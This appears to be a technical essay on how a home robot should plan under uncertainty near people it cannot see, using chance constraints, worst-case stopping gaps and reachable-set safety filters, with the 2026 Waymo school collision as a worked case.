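The instruction "Just pour it" contains no information about the liquid. The robot should also repeat back any fact it stores. One *EgoAsk* participant complained that the reply "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't show what the system had remembered. A reply such as "I've noted that the bottle by the sink is tap water" lets the owner correct an error that could otherwise affect every later job.

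### While the robot waits

The robot should reach a position it can safely hold before it asks. The bottle should be closed, upright and away from the bucket. If a doubt arises while the robot is pouring, it should stop, close the bottle and move it away before speaking. If it detects gas, it should warn people to leave the room instead of asking them to come and look.

The robot should leave the pan on the stove and, if it can do both safely, turn off the burner and turn the handle inwards. If it is already holding the pan, it should return the pan to the stove by a route it can still see is clear, or put it on a nearby heatproof surface out of a child's reach. If neither is possible, it should stand still and hold the pan level, because turning round could swing the pan over floor the robot hasn't checked.

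Asking a question can bring people closer. A parent who walks over to inspect the bottle may have a toddler following, so the robot should keep its detectors running and its arms still while it waits for an answer. It can ask from a distance and show a picture of the bottle on a phone, which also lets someone outside the kitchen answer.

If nobody replies within a fixed time, the robot should keep to the default it announced. When a reply comes, the robot has to check anything that may have changed while it waited. After ten minutes, an answer about the bottle may still be good if nobody has moved or refilled it, but the robot has to look again at the floor behind the counter.

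## Going ahead under a limit on the chance of harm

Looking and asking rarely remove all doubt. Even after a clear image of the whole floor, there is a 1.1% chance that a child is behind the counter, and the robot's estimate of where a person is standing is never exact. The robot therefore needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable before it can carry the pan.

A chance constraint requires the probability of a failure to stay below a stated limit, written Δ:

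maximize the expected reward, subject to P(failure at any step of the task) ≤ Δ

The builder lists what counts as a failure, such as touching a person with the pan. If the limit Δ is 0.001, the robot may plan a trip only when the chance of such a failure is at most one in a thousand.

If harm is instead a penalty in the reward, the risk a robot accepts depends on how much it gains by finishing the task. In the bottle example, the robot lost 200 points for releasing chlorine and 4 for leaving the bottle full, so it poured whenever the chance of chlorine was below 2%. If it lost 20 points for leaving the bottle full, it would pour at any chance below 10%, although chlorine would be just as harmful. The limit in a chance constraint doesn't change with the reward for finishing. However, a chance constraint gives the robot no reason to reduce risk that is already below the limit. If a route with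 a risk of 0.0009 is one second faster than a route with no risk, the robot takes the riskier one. Keeping a penalty as well as the constraint prevents this.

### Dividing the risk budget

The limit covers the whole trip, so the planner has to divide it among the steps. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With 20 steps, the robot stays within a limit of 0.001 if each step has a risk of at most 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005.

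The planner then converts each share into a distance. Suppose a person is standing beside the route, and the robot's estimate of the gap between them has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The error exceeds 3.89 standard deviations in the dangerous direction with probability 0.00005, so the robot has to plan a margin of 3.89 × 0.10, or about 0.39 m. If another look halves the standard deviation, the margin also halves, to about 0.19 m. The robot may need that smaller margin to find a route through a narrow kitchen.

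The union bound holds even when the errors at different steps are related, but it can then be too cautious. If the error were the same at all 20 steps, the robot would fail at all of them or none, and a margin of 0.31 m would be enough.

Giving every step an equal share of the risk is often wasteful. Suppose 19 of the steps cross open floor and one passes between the counter and the person. The planner could give each open step 0.00001 and the narrow one 0.00081, which still adds up to 0.001. The margin rises to 0.43 m on the open floor, which has room for it, and falls to 0.32 m at the narrow step. Iterative risk allocation, which MIT lecture slides date to 2008, finds such a division automatically. It plans a route with equal shares, moves risk from steps that don't need their full share to steps where the margin restricts the route, and plans again until the route stops improving.

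The robot also has to keep track of how much of its allowed risk it has already used. If it makes a new plan every second and allows each one a 0.1% chance of harm, the risk could add up to 2% over twenty plans.

### Planning a single path

Early planners applied these ideas to robots and aircraft with uncertain positions. *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) represents the uncertainty with particles, each a sampled possible outcome. The planner chooses commands that keep the share of failing particles within the limit. This works for error distributions of any shape, but with a limit of 0.001 the planner needs at least 1,000 particles before it can allow one to fail, and more particles require more computation.

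Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, used margins instead. An obstacle complicates the search because the planner has to choose which side to pass on as well as how far away to stay. Their method, branch and bound, discards a group of choices when even the best path in the group could not beat one it has already found. A faster version may not find the best path, but it gives a firm bound on how much worse its path could be. They tested it on an aircraft avoiding obstacles.

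*Chance Constrained RRT for Probabilistic Robustness to Environmental Uncertainty* (2010) describes a planner fast enough to run while the vehicle moves. It grows a tree of short, randomly chosen motions, keeps those that satisfy the chance constraint, and can handle obstacles that are uncertain or moving.

A single path can't include a conditional step such as "lean round the counter, then go on only if nobody is there". To plan such a step, the planner has to consider what the robot might observe on the way.

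### Planning over beliefs

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced RAO\*, a search algorithm that plans under a limit on the chance of harm. Starting from the current belief, it considers each action, each observation that might follow and the belief that would result, and repeats this up to a fixed number of steps. It then returns a policy with an action for each outcome, such as carrying the pan if the detector reports nobody and waiting otherwise.

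The algorithm also tracks the execution risk, which is the probability of failing at least once from a given belief onwards. If p is the risk at the next step and p′ is the average execution risk afterwards, provided that step goes well, then

execution risk = p + (1 − p) × p′

Calculating the exact risk of every branch would take too long, so RAO\* uses an estimate that never exceeds the true risk. If even that estimate is over the limit, the algorithm drops the branch. Its developers demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents.

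Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that a branch can pass this test and still break the limit, so the planner has to check the remaining actions again. RAO\* also needs a finite list of states and observations, but positions on a kitchen floor vary continuously.

### Checking the limit once or at every belief

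The limit's effect depends heavily on when the planner applies it. The table shows the risk of carrying the pan past the counter, using the earlier detector with a 5% prior, a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. It assumes that the robot would touch a child on 1% of the trips when one was there.

| Detector's report | Trips in 1,000 | Chance of a child | Risk of going past |
|---|---|---|---|
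| Not yet available | 1,000 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Nobody | 941 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| A child | 59 | 68% | 0.0068 |

A robot that ignored its detector would have an average risk of 0.0005, within a limit of 0.001. If the limit is checked only at the start, the robot may therefore carry the pan past the counter even after detecting a child. Checking the limit again each time the robot updates its belief rules this out, because the risk after the detection is 0.0068.

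Zhitnikov and Indelman trace this problem to averaging over future observations. They say RAO\* fixes part of it by applying the limit from each belief at which the robot still has to act, but each of those checks averages over everything that could follow. Their own rule requires that, in at least a share 1 − ε of the possible sequences of beliefs, every belief gives at least a probability δ of being safe. In this kitchen, with δ at 0.999, setting ε to 0 would stop the robot from going past a detected child, but setting it to 0.06 would not, because the detector reports a child on only 5.9% of trips. In simulation, their algorithms were much faster than the chance-constrained baseline and performed equally well on collisions.

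The stricter check can leave a robot with nothing it is allowed to do. If a toddler walks up while the robot is holding the pan, then going on, turning back and standing still may all have a risk above 0.001. The builder has to plan for this, for example by having the robot take the least risky action and record that it exceeded the limit.

### Learning to estimate failure

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, trained a neural network to estimate the execution risk, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate every future to the end. The system works in four stages:

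1. It runs many simulated tasks. If a run ends in failure, it marks every earlier belief in that run as one that led to failure.
2. The network receives the mean and spread of a belief. It learns to predict the reward still to come, the best action and the probability of failure.
3. When the robot has to act, a tree search tries out sequences of actions and uses the network's predictions in place of the futures it has no time to explore.
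4. The search chooses the most promising action whose estimated risk is below a threshold.

The threshold can rise above the stated limit, so the limit is only a target. The threshold goes up whenever the search tries an action whose risk is over it, and otherwise comes down by a smaller amount. It always stays high enough to leave at least one action available. Suppose the limit is 1% and the available actions have estimated risks of 3%, 8% and 20%. The search will permit the 3% action, and may later permit the 8% one if it keeps finding risks above the threshold.

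The table shows the share of 100 simulated runs that failed. In the position task, an agent must stop at a set point on a line and can locate itself well only by first moving towards a light. The other tasks are avoiding another aircraft and storing carbon dioxide underground without a leak.

| Version | Position, limit 1% | Aircraft, limit 1% | Carbon dioxide, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1% | 0% | 5% |
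| Threshold fixed at the limit | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Network without the search | 1% | 0% | 6% |

Fixing the threshold made the system much less safe, so a strict limit in the software evidently doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. This may be because, if every action appears to exceed a fixed limit, the search can no longer tell the safer ones from the more dangerous ones.

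In the position task, Moss and colleagues also compared the constrained planner with a similar planner that used penalties, which they varied from 10 to 1,000 points. The constrained planner achieved a better combination of reward and safety, without a search for the right penalty. But 100 runs are too few to judge a strict limit, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

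### Separate layers for the goal, the look and the limit

In the layered design by Vahs and colleagues, the belief consists of thousands of particles, each a possible position of the robot, and three controllers use it:

- **Goal:** a simple controller steers the average of the particles towards the destination.
- **Information:** a second controller measures uncertainty as the radius of a ball around that average that contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A function learned in simulation indicates which movements will shrink the ball. The controller changes the goal command only as much as is needed to make progress on this.
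- **Safety:** a safety filter ranks the particles by how close each has come to danger since the last measurement. With 8,000 particles and a 1% limit, it sets aside the worst 79 and makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the other 7,921 safe.

The researchers tried different combinations of these layers in 100 simulations of each of two tasks. In the light task, the robot gets its best measurements at the edge of the forbidden area. In the antenna task, it can measure only its distance from an antenna. The last row shows results for a tree search that decides every 0.1 seconds.

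| Controller | Light: reached goal | Light: stayed safe | Light: both | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and safety | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Tree search | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

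With the safety filter but no information gathering, the robot in the antenna task mostly stayed safe by not reaching its destination. Without the filter, it entered the forbidden area to get a better measurement. The comparison with tree search is less conclusive because that method was solving a different problem, maximizing a reward under a limit on average cost. The comparison did not include Moss and colleagues' planner.

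The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the filter allows a risk of δ between one measurement and the next, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over M measurements is (1 − δ)^M. At five measurements a second, a δ of 1% guarantees only about a 61% chance of staying safe for 10 seconds, or 50 measurements. Guaranteeing 99.9% over the same period would require a δ of about 0.002% and roughly 50,000 particles. The paper's formula for choosing δ appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it would allow a risk of about 13% between measurements for the same target. The correct formula is δ = 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/M), where Δ is the limit on risk for the whole task.

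In another simulated task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues raised the limit to 10% per measurement because the robot, given its initial belief about its position, would not otherwise have moved. Over 50 measurements, that limit guarantees only about a 0.5% chance of staying safe, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The robot could also get stuck when the safety filter kept blocking its movement towards the goal. In the example shown, it got free by switching to the most informative movement after one second without progress, but this rule is not guaranteed to work every time.

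The team also ran the design on a real platform that floats on air bearings. The information controller ran 10 times a second and the safety filter 50 times. The platform reached its goal by bumping into walls to find its position. It already had a map of the forbidden areas, so the experiment didn't involve finding an unknown person.

### When ignorance looks safe

All these methods depend on a computed probability of harm, which can fall when the robot has less information. Suppose the robot estimates that a person is 0.5 m to the side of its path, and contact occurs within 0.2 m. The table gives results for a normally distributed error in this estimate.

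| Standard deviation of the error | Computed risk | Computed risk if the estimate were directly in the path | 99% region for the person's distance to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.1% | 95% | 0.24 to 0.76 m |
| 0.3 m | 15% | 50% | −0.27 to 1.27 m |
| 3 m | 5% | 5% | −7.2 to 8.2 m |

As the error grows from 0.1 m, more of the probability spreads into the path and the risk rises, peaking at about 19% near 0.5 m. Beyond that, the risk falls because the probability spreads so widely that less of it lies within the 0.4 m strip where contact occurs. With a limit of 10%, the robot would therefore stop if its camera had an error of 0.3 m but carry on with a worse camera that had an error of 3 m.

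Satellite operators call this probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains why it is dangerous. When the error in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined size, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. The third column of the table shows the same problem in the kitchen. With an error of 3 m, the calculation gives about 95% confidence that the robot will miss the person, wherever the detector locates them.

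The false confidence theorem shows that this is a general feature of such calculations. For any true situation, there is a false statement that the calculation will almost always rate as almost certain. The proof is short:

1. Take a small region around the true value.
2. The probability inside it can't exceed the region's size multiplied by the highest point of the probability curve, so a small enough region gets very little.
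3. Probabilities add up to 1, so the statement "the true value is outside this region" gets nearly all the belief, and it is false.

Most false statements of this kind, such as "the person is not within a millimetre of this spot", are unimportant, but the theorem matters when the small region is where people get hurt. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) likewise treats probability dilution as a special case of false confidence.

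Balch and colleagues conclude that Bayesians are wrong to assign probabilities to fixed but unknown facts. A robot builder doesn't need to go that far. If the prior comes from records of where people really stand, a computed risk of 5% can be correct on average over many trips, and they allow in a footnote that such a figure may count as an ordinary frequency. But a normal curve 3 m wide is rarely based on such records, and it may place much of the probability outside the kitchen walls. If a person must be somewhere on 12 square metres of floor, with every spot equally likely, the risk of contact at any one robot position is about 1%, and a worse camera can't lower it further.

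Lowering the limit does not reliably solve the problem. A NASA group treats a computed collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error is 10 times the satellites' combined size, 65% when it is 20 times, and none above about 34 times. The right threshold depends on the quality of the data, so it would have to be different for every encounter.

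They propose using a confidence region instead. The operator draws a region around each satellite that contains its true position at a known rate, and moves the satellite if the regions overlap. With regions extending four standard deviations, this caps the collision rate at 0.227% per encounter, provided the errors are normal and unbiased. In the kitchen, a 99% region lets the robot pass at an error of 0.1 m, because the region's nearest edge is 0.24 m from the path. A larger error enlarges the region, so it can only make the robot more cautious. At 0.3 m and 3 m, the region covers the path and the robot has to wait.

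This can stop the robot completely, since a region 15 m wide covers the whole kitchen. Overlap means only that the data haven't ruled out a collision, not that one is likely. Balch and colleagues say the most reasonable response is usually to collect more data while there is time, which for the robot means looking again. They are more doubtful about another proposal, which replaces a diluted probability with the highest value that any size of error would give. In the example, the robot would use 19% for every error above 0.5 m.

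### Choosing the limit

A limit of 0.001 per trip allows a robot that carries a hot pan three times a day, or 1,095 times a year, about one failure per home per year. Across 10,000 homes, that is about 30 failures a day. Allowing only one a year across all those homes would require a limit of about 1 in 11 million per trip. The margin would grow only from 0.39 m to 0.57 m under the earlier formula. The increase is this small because the formula assumes that even extremely rare errors follow the normal curve. A detector that occasionally confuses a person with their reflection in the oven door makes errors of a metre or more, and the builder would have to measure how often that happens.

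A single limit also treats all failures alike. Brushing an adult's sleeve with an empty gripper would count as much toward the limit as scalding a child. One remedy is to multiply each failure's probability by a severity score and limit the total, but the robot can then accept a higher risk of scalding in exchange for fewer bumps. Separate limits for each kind of injury prevent that trade. Moss and colleagues use only one limit in their planner and leave multiple kinds of failure to future work.

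Someone also has to choose the limit. Moss and colleagues note that industries such as aviation already use target failure probabilities, and the NASA group sets its thresholds using records of past encounters. A home robot has few such records, and its builder has an interest in keeping it moving. Vahs and colleagues loosened their limit to keep their robot moving, but only a robot was at risk. The builder should publish the limit, as it should the assumed costs of injuries, and state whether the limit applies per trip or per year and which injuries it covers. The owner should be able to tighten the limit but not loosen it, because other people share the risk.

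Even a well-chosen limit doesn't protect a person whom the robot's belief leaves out. The risk of touching a child is the probability that one is there multiplied by the probability of contact if so. If the belief contains no child, the calculated risk is zero, and the robot can pass close to the end of the counter without using any of its risk budget. Confidence regions don't help either, because the robot has no estimate of the child's position to draw one around. The planner therefore needs to include a possible person in every hidden space big enough to hold one. After a clear image, the 1.1% chance of a child and the 1% chance of contact give a risk of about 0.0001, which is already twice what one step would get if the budget were divided equally.

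That figure is only as reliable as the prior used to calculate it. A builder who doesn't trust the prior can instead apply the limit to the risk of contact assuming a child is there. In this example that risk is 0.01, ten times the limit of 0.001, so the robot would have to slow down or take a wider route, however unlikely it was that a child was there.

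## Choosing speed and distance near blind spots

If the robot has to assume that a child is behind the counter, it will need to go slower or take a wider route. The worst-case approach calculates how much slower or wider. The planner assumes that every hidden area contains someone who may come out at any moment, in any direction, at up to a set speed. The robot must always be able to stop before they could collide. This approach doesn't require a prior estimate of how often children are behind counters.

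### The gap needed to stop

Suppose the robot is driving towards the end of the counter at speed v when a child comes out and walks straight at it at speed h. The robot takes t seconds to detect the child and start braking, then slows down at a constant rate a.

1. During the reaction time, the robot travels v·t.
2. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot travels another v²/(2a).
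3. The child keeps walking until the robot has stopped, which is t + v/a seconds, and covers h·(t + v/a).

The robot therefore has to start with at least this much room between itself and the hidden floor:

gap = v·t + v²/(2a) + h·(t + v/a)

With t = 0.2 s, a = 2 m/s² and h = 1.6 m/s, the gap is 0.20 + 0.25 + 1.12 = 1.57 m at 1 m/s, and 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.88 m at 0.5 m/s. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, but most of the gap is the distance the child walks, which falls only from 1.12 m to 0.72 m.

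The 1.6 m/s walking speed comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far safety sensors must be from dangerous machinery. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, adds three allowances to the sum of the same distances: how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, the error in the person's measured position, and the error in the robot's. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this approach. With 0.1 m for each of the two position errors, the kitchen robot would need 1.77 m at 1 m/s. These standards are for workplaces, and a running child can easily exceed 1.6 m/s.

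A builder often knows the gap and needs the speed. Solving the formula for v gives

v = √((a·t + h)² + 2a·(gap − h·t)) − (a·t + h)

The table uses the same reaction time and braking as before, without the allowances. The 3 m/s for a running child is our assumption.

| Gap to the hidden floor | Top speed, person walking at 1.6 m/s | Top speed, child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | None | None |
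| 0.6 m | 0.26 m/s | None |
| 0.88 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.74 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| 1.57 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

At 0.3 m, no speed is slow enough, because a walking person covers 0.32 m before the robot has even begun to brake.

The reaction time starts when the child comes into view and includes every frame in which the detector misses them. At 1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m to the gap the robot needs. A single run of a vision-language model that runs 7 to 9 times a second could use up most of the 0.2 seconds, so the robot needs a faster detector for this job.

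Stronger brakes would help, but a pan of hot oil limits how hard the robot can brake. Slowing at 2 m/s² tilts the oil's surface by about 11.5°, which raises it by nearly 3 cm at the front edge of a 28 cm pan, and sloshing can take it higher. At 4 m/s² the rise would be nearly 6 cm. The builder should measure how hard the robot can brake with a full pan without spilling, and use that figure for a.

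Even if the robot stops in time, a child can still run into the pan and get burned. The robot should carry the pan above a small child's reach and on the side away from the counter.

### Reachable sets for hidden people

The formula assumes every encounter is head-on. If the child comes out from the side, the robot's own travel doesn't bring the two closer, so at 1 m/s a sideways gap of 1.12 m would be enough. A reachable set accounts for this geometry because it contains every place a hidden person could have reached after a given time.

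Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, start from each area that the robot's sensors can't cover. To find the set for s seconds ahead, they extend the area in every direction by

h·s + r

where r allows for the size of the robot and the person, errors in their positions, and any extra clearance. If r is 0.4 m and h is 1.6 m/s, the set extends 1.2 m beyond the hidden floor after half a second. A planned path is safe if the robot is outside the set for each moment at that moment. It can drive over a spot that a hidden person couldn't reach until later.

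Their software encloses each hidden area in a polygon without inward corners and moves the sides outward at the person's assumed speed between observations. This makes the calculation fast and errs towards caution. Behind an L-shaped counter, though, a single polygon could also cover floor that the robot can see, so a builder may want to divide the hidden area into pieces.

An earlier method that Kim and colleagues describe also uses past observations to make the sets smaller. If the robot saw one second ago that the floor behind the counter was empty, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could since have reached only the parts of it within 1.6 m of somewhere the robot couldn't see. In a small kitchen, this helps for a second or two.

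### Keeping an escape manoeuvre available

A robot can be outside every reachable set now and still be moving too fast to stay outside them. An ordinary safety filter that considers only detected people may let this happen, and by the time someone appears, no command can prevent the collision. OcclusionCBF is a safety filter that prevents it by always keeping a backup manoeuvre available. At each update, the filter goes through four steps:

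1. It predicts the reachable sets over a short period ahead.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the robot's current position and speed.
3. It checks that the simulated robot stays outside the sets throughout, and ends somewhere from which continuing the manoeuvre would remain safe.
4. It finds the command closest to the planner's that preserves these safety margins.

The last step is a filter that uses a control barrier function to limit how quickly a margin may shrink. In a simple version, the maximum rate per second is twice the margin's current size. With 0.5 m to spare, the robot may close in at up to 1 m/s, but with 0.1 m to spare, it may close in at only 0.2 m/s. If the planner's command already meets the limits, the filter doesn't change it.

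In the tests, the robot's backup manoeuvre was usually to retreat from the nearest hidden areas, and it stopped only when there were none. A kitchen robot would need a different manoeuvre, because it could back into someone while carrying a hot pan. Stopping with the pan level is probably better, provided the robot starts slowing down early enough.

The mathematical guarantee is that the robot always has a permitted command and never hits a hidden person whose movements the sets cover. The proof relies on the backup manoeuvre, which meets all the limits itself and so is always available. It also relies on several assumptions:

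- **A known speed limit.** Nobody moves faster than the assumed speed, which was 1 m/s in the tests. That is slower than the ISO walking speed.
- **Full coverage.** The predicted areas include every place where someone could be hidden. A map that marks unknown floor as free breaks this assumption.
- **No sudden loss of the escape.** After each new observation, the backup manoeuvre must still pass the check. Someone who opens a refrigerator door can create a hidden area right beside the robot, too close for any manoeuvre to pass.
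- **Continuous checking.** The real software checks only a series of moments, so a violation could occur between two of them.

The guarantee also does not cover cases where the detector misses a child in plain view. In the simulations, every controller received the exact position and velocity of an obstacle as soon as it came into view.

### Tests against five other controllers

Kim and colleagues simulated a small round robot crossing a 30 m by 30 m square among moving obstacles that hid one another. They used one kind of robot that could accelerate in any direction, but only at 1 m/s², and another that could change speed instantly but turned slowly. For each kind and each level of crowding, they tested all the controllers in the same 100 random scenes. The table gives the computing time per update in the most crowded scenes, which had 50 small obstacles for the first robot and 30 for the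 second.

| Controller | Treatment of hidden obstacles | Slow to accelerate | Slow to turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | Ignores them | 0.8 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Single-Hypothesis MPC | Plans one path around a combined risk area | 15.4 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Control-Tree MPC | Plans a branch for each possibility | 117.0 ms | 58.9 ms |
| OA-MPC | Plans around reachable sets and requires a stop at the end | 186.9 ms | 117.5 ms |
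| OACP | Plans an exploring path and a fallback path together | 88.8 ms | 78.5 ms |
| OcclusionCBF | Keeps a backup manoeuvre outside the reachable sets | 3.9 ms | 4.5 ms |

OcclusionCBF, with all its limits enforced, had the highest success rate at every level of crowding. In the most crowded scenes, it succeeded in 70% of trials with the robot that was slow to accelerate and 86% with the one that was slow to turn. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OA-MPC, which was originally designed for scenes where whatever blocks the view doesn't move.

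The other 30% and 14% of trials ended in a collision or with no permitted command. Neither can happen if all the assumptions hold, so these scenes must have violated some of them. One likely weakness is the final check for the robot that was slow to accelerate. The backup simulation lasted only 0.25 seconds, too short for a full stop, so the researchers required an extra 0.5 m of clearance at the end. That equals the robot's braking distance from its top speed of 1 m/s. But braking takes a second, and an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s would travel another metre in that time. Loosening this final check improved the results in the denser scenes but gave up the guarantee.

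The team also tested OcclusionCBF on a real wheeled robot, with a second robot approaching from behind a wall. With the ordinary filter, the robot reacted too late and the two collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden area before it had detected anything, and reached its goal. The demonstration covered one crossing, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

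On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary statement, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car.

At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo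 under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, fire department responders examined and released her.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released video.

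The 14 mph figure is plausible as a claim about reaction time. If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the human would only have had to start braking about a quarter of a second later than the car to produce that figure. But the comparison starts with the human in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether an attentive driver would have been going 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

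Constant braking over a fixed distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. From 17 mph to 6 mph, that amount is 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if its speed had been at most

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

On the same assumptions, a car going at the posted limit of 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and a car still going at 15 mph would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare.

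This calculation is only a rough guide. It leaves out reaction time and the time brakes take to reach full force. A slower car would have covered less ground before its brakes took hold, so it might have stopped in time from slightly above 15.9 mph. Both speeds are approximate, and changing the starting speed by half a mile per hour changes the answer by about as much. A slower car would also have been somewhere else when the girl ran out, and since she was nearly across, it might have missed her without stopping. The calculation does show how steeply the speed at contact depends on the speed of approach.

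The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its own inquiry on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the inquiry covers whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and how Waymo responded after the impact. The *Resume* describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. Either way, the row of vehicles was a clue that a child might be hidden. NHTSA later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and works out their speed limits.

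NHTSA's January inquiry into the collision appears to still be open. In November 2026, NHTSA began a separate examination of 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour near school buses. A Reuters report on it, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentioned the January inquiry but gave no outcome. A later summary on the Albanian news site Albeu, *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), says NHTSA is still investigating the collision. NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its statement in March.

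### When caution stops the robot

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it can leave a robot unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In a crowded or cluttered place, the reachable sets spread until they cover every route, so the robot keeps waiting even though the chance of hitting anyone may be tiny.

The objection to a strict worst-case rule is strong on the street, because no city would accept the speeds it requires. If a car passes a queue of vehicles with 1 m to spare, a child running out at 3 m/s reaches its path in a third of a second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 1.1 m/s (2.4 mph) or less. The rule would hold cars to that speed beside every row of parked vehicles.

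In a kitchen, the same caution causes little delay. A robot passing the end of the counter at 0.26 m/s, the limit for a gap of 0.6 m, takes about 8 seconds to cover 2 m, compared with 2 seconds at full speed. Few people would mind the extra 6 seconds. Gaps under 0.32 m are more difficult because no speed is acceptable there, and a narrow kitchen may have several.

Builders can reduce the problem while still planning for the worst case. Moving the robot for a better view or adding a camera on the far wall shrinks the hidden area before the robot has to drive past. Builders can also rule out cupboards with child locks and openings too small for a child as places where a child might be hidden. A faster detector shortens every distance the robot must keep. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the impassable limit would fall from 0.32 m to 0.16 m.

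Assuming that hidden people move more slowly would also let the robot move more freely, but it wouldn't reduce the risk, because the safety guarantee would no longer cover anyone walking at a normal pace. Robots in crowds sometimes rely on people to make way for them, but this helps much less at a blind corner, where the hidden person can't see the robot either. Making a sound before the corner might help with an adult, but it could draw a curious toddler closer.

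Filters such as OcclusionCBF reduce needless stopping because they intervene only when a command would leave the robot with no escape, but the robot can still freeze. Some of the failed trials in the crowded simulations may have ended because the filter found no permitted command. A real robot needs a rule for what to do when that happens. For the kitchen robot, a reasonable default is to brake smoothly and hold the pan high.

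### Comparison with probabilistic planning

A probabilistic planner avoids freezing by giving less weight to unlikely events. It can drive faster past a hidden area where people are rare, or use a chance constraint to limit the risk it accepts. Chen and colleagues took this approach when they simulated a car passing an obstacle. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that serve its goals and reduce its uncertainty. The car slows as it approaches and moves sideways to see round the obstacle sooner.

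When it plans, the car also simulates some of the possible pedestrians suddenly surging forward, turning back or freezing. These simulated moves affect the plan but not the belief, so the car can prepare for them without treating them as likely. The table compares three simpler cars with versions of this planner that all use a prior of 0.8. Each result comes from 600 runs.

| Planner | Collisions | Average time to pass safely |
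|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed near the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Learned by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Belief, no abrupt moves imagined | 9.5% | 8.0 s |
| Belief, abrupt moves for 30% of possible pedestrians | 5.3% | 8.7 s |
| Belief, abrupt moves for 80% of possible pedestrians | 2.3% | 9.1 s |

The fixed slow speed halved the collisions but still failed in 86.7% of the runs where a pedestrian rushed out at the last moment. That speed was a rule of thumb, whereas the stopping formula would have based it on the gap. With a prior of 0.4, the belief-based car took about as long on average as the car with the fixed slow speed but had less than a third as many collisions. The average times exclude runs that ended in a collision, so they are a rough guide to the delay.

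A collision rate of 2.3% is still far too high for a robot with a hot pan, although the test was harsher than real life because a difficult pedestrian was always there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike formal reachability analysis, offers no absolute guarantee. Their method also does badly when the prior is too low. A worst-case planner doesn't need a prior, but it fails when someone moves faster than the assumed speed or comes from an area that the map wrongly marks as visible.

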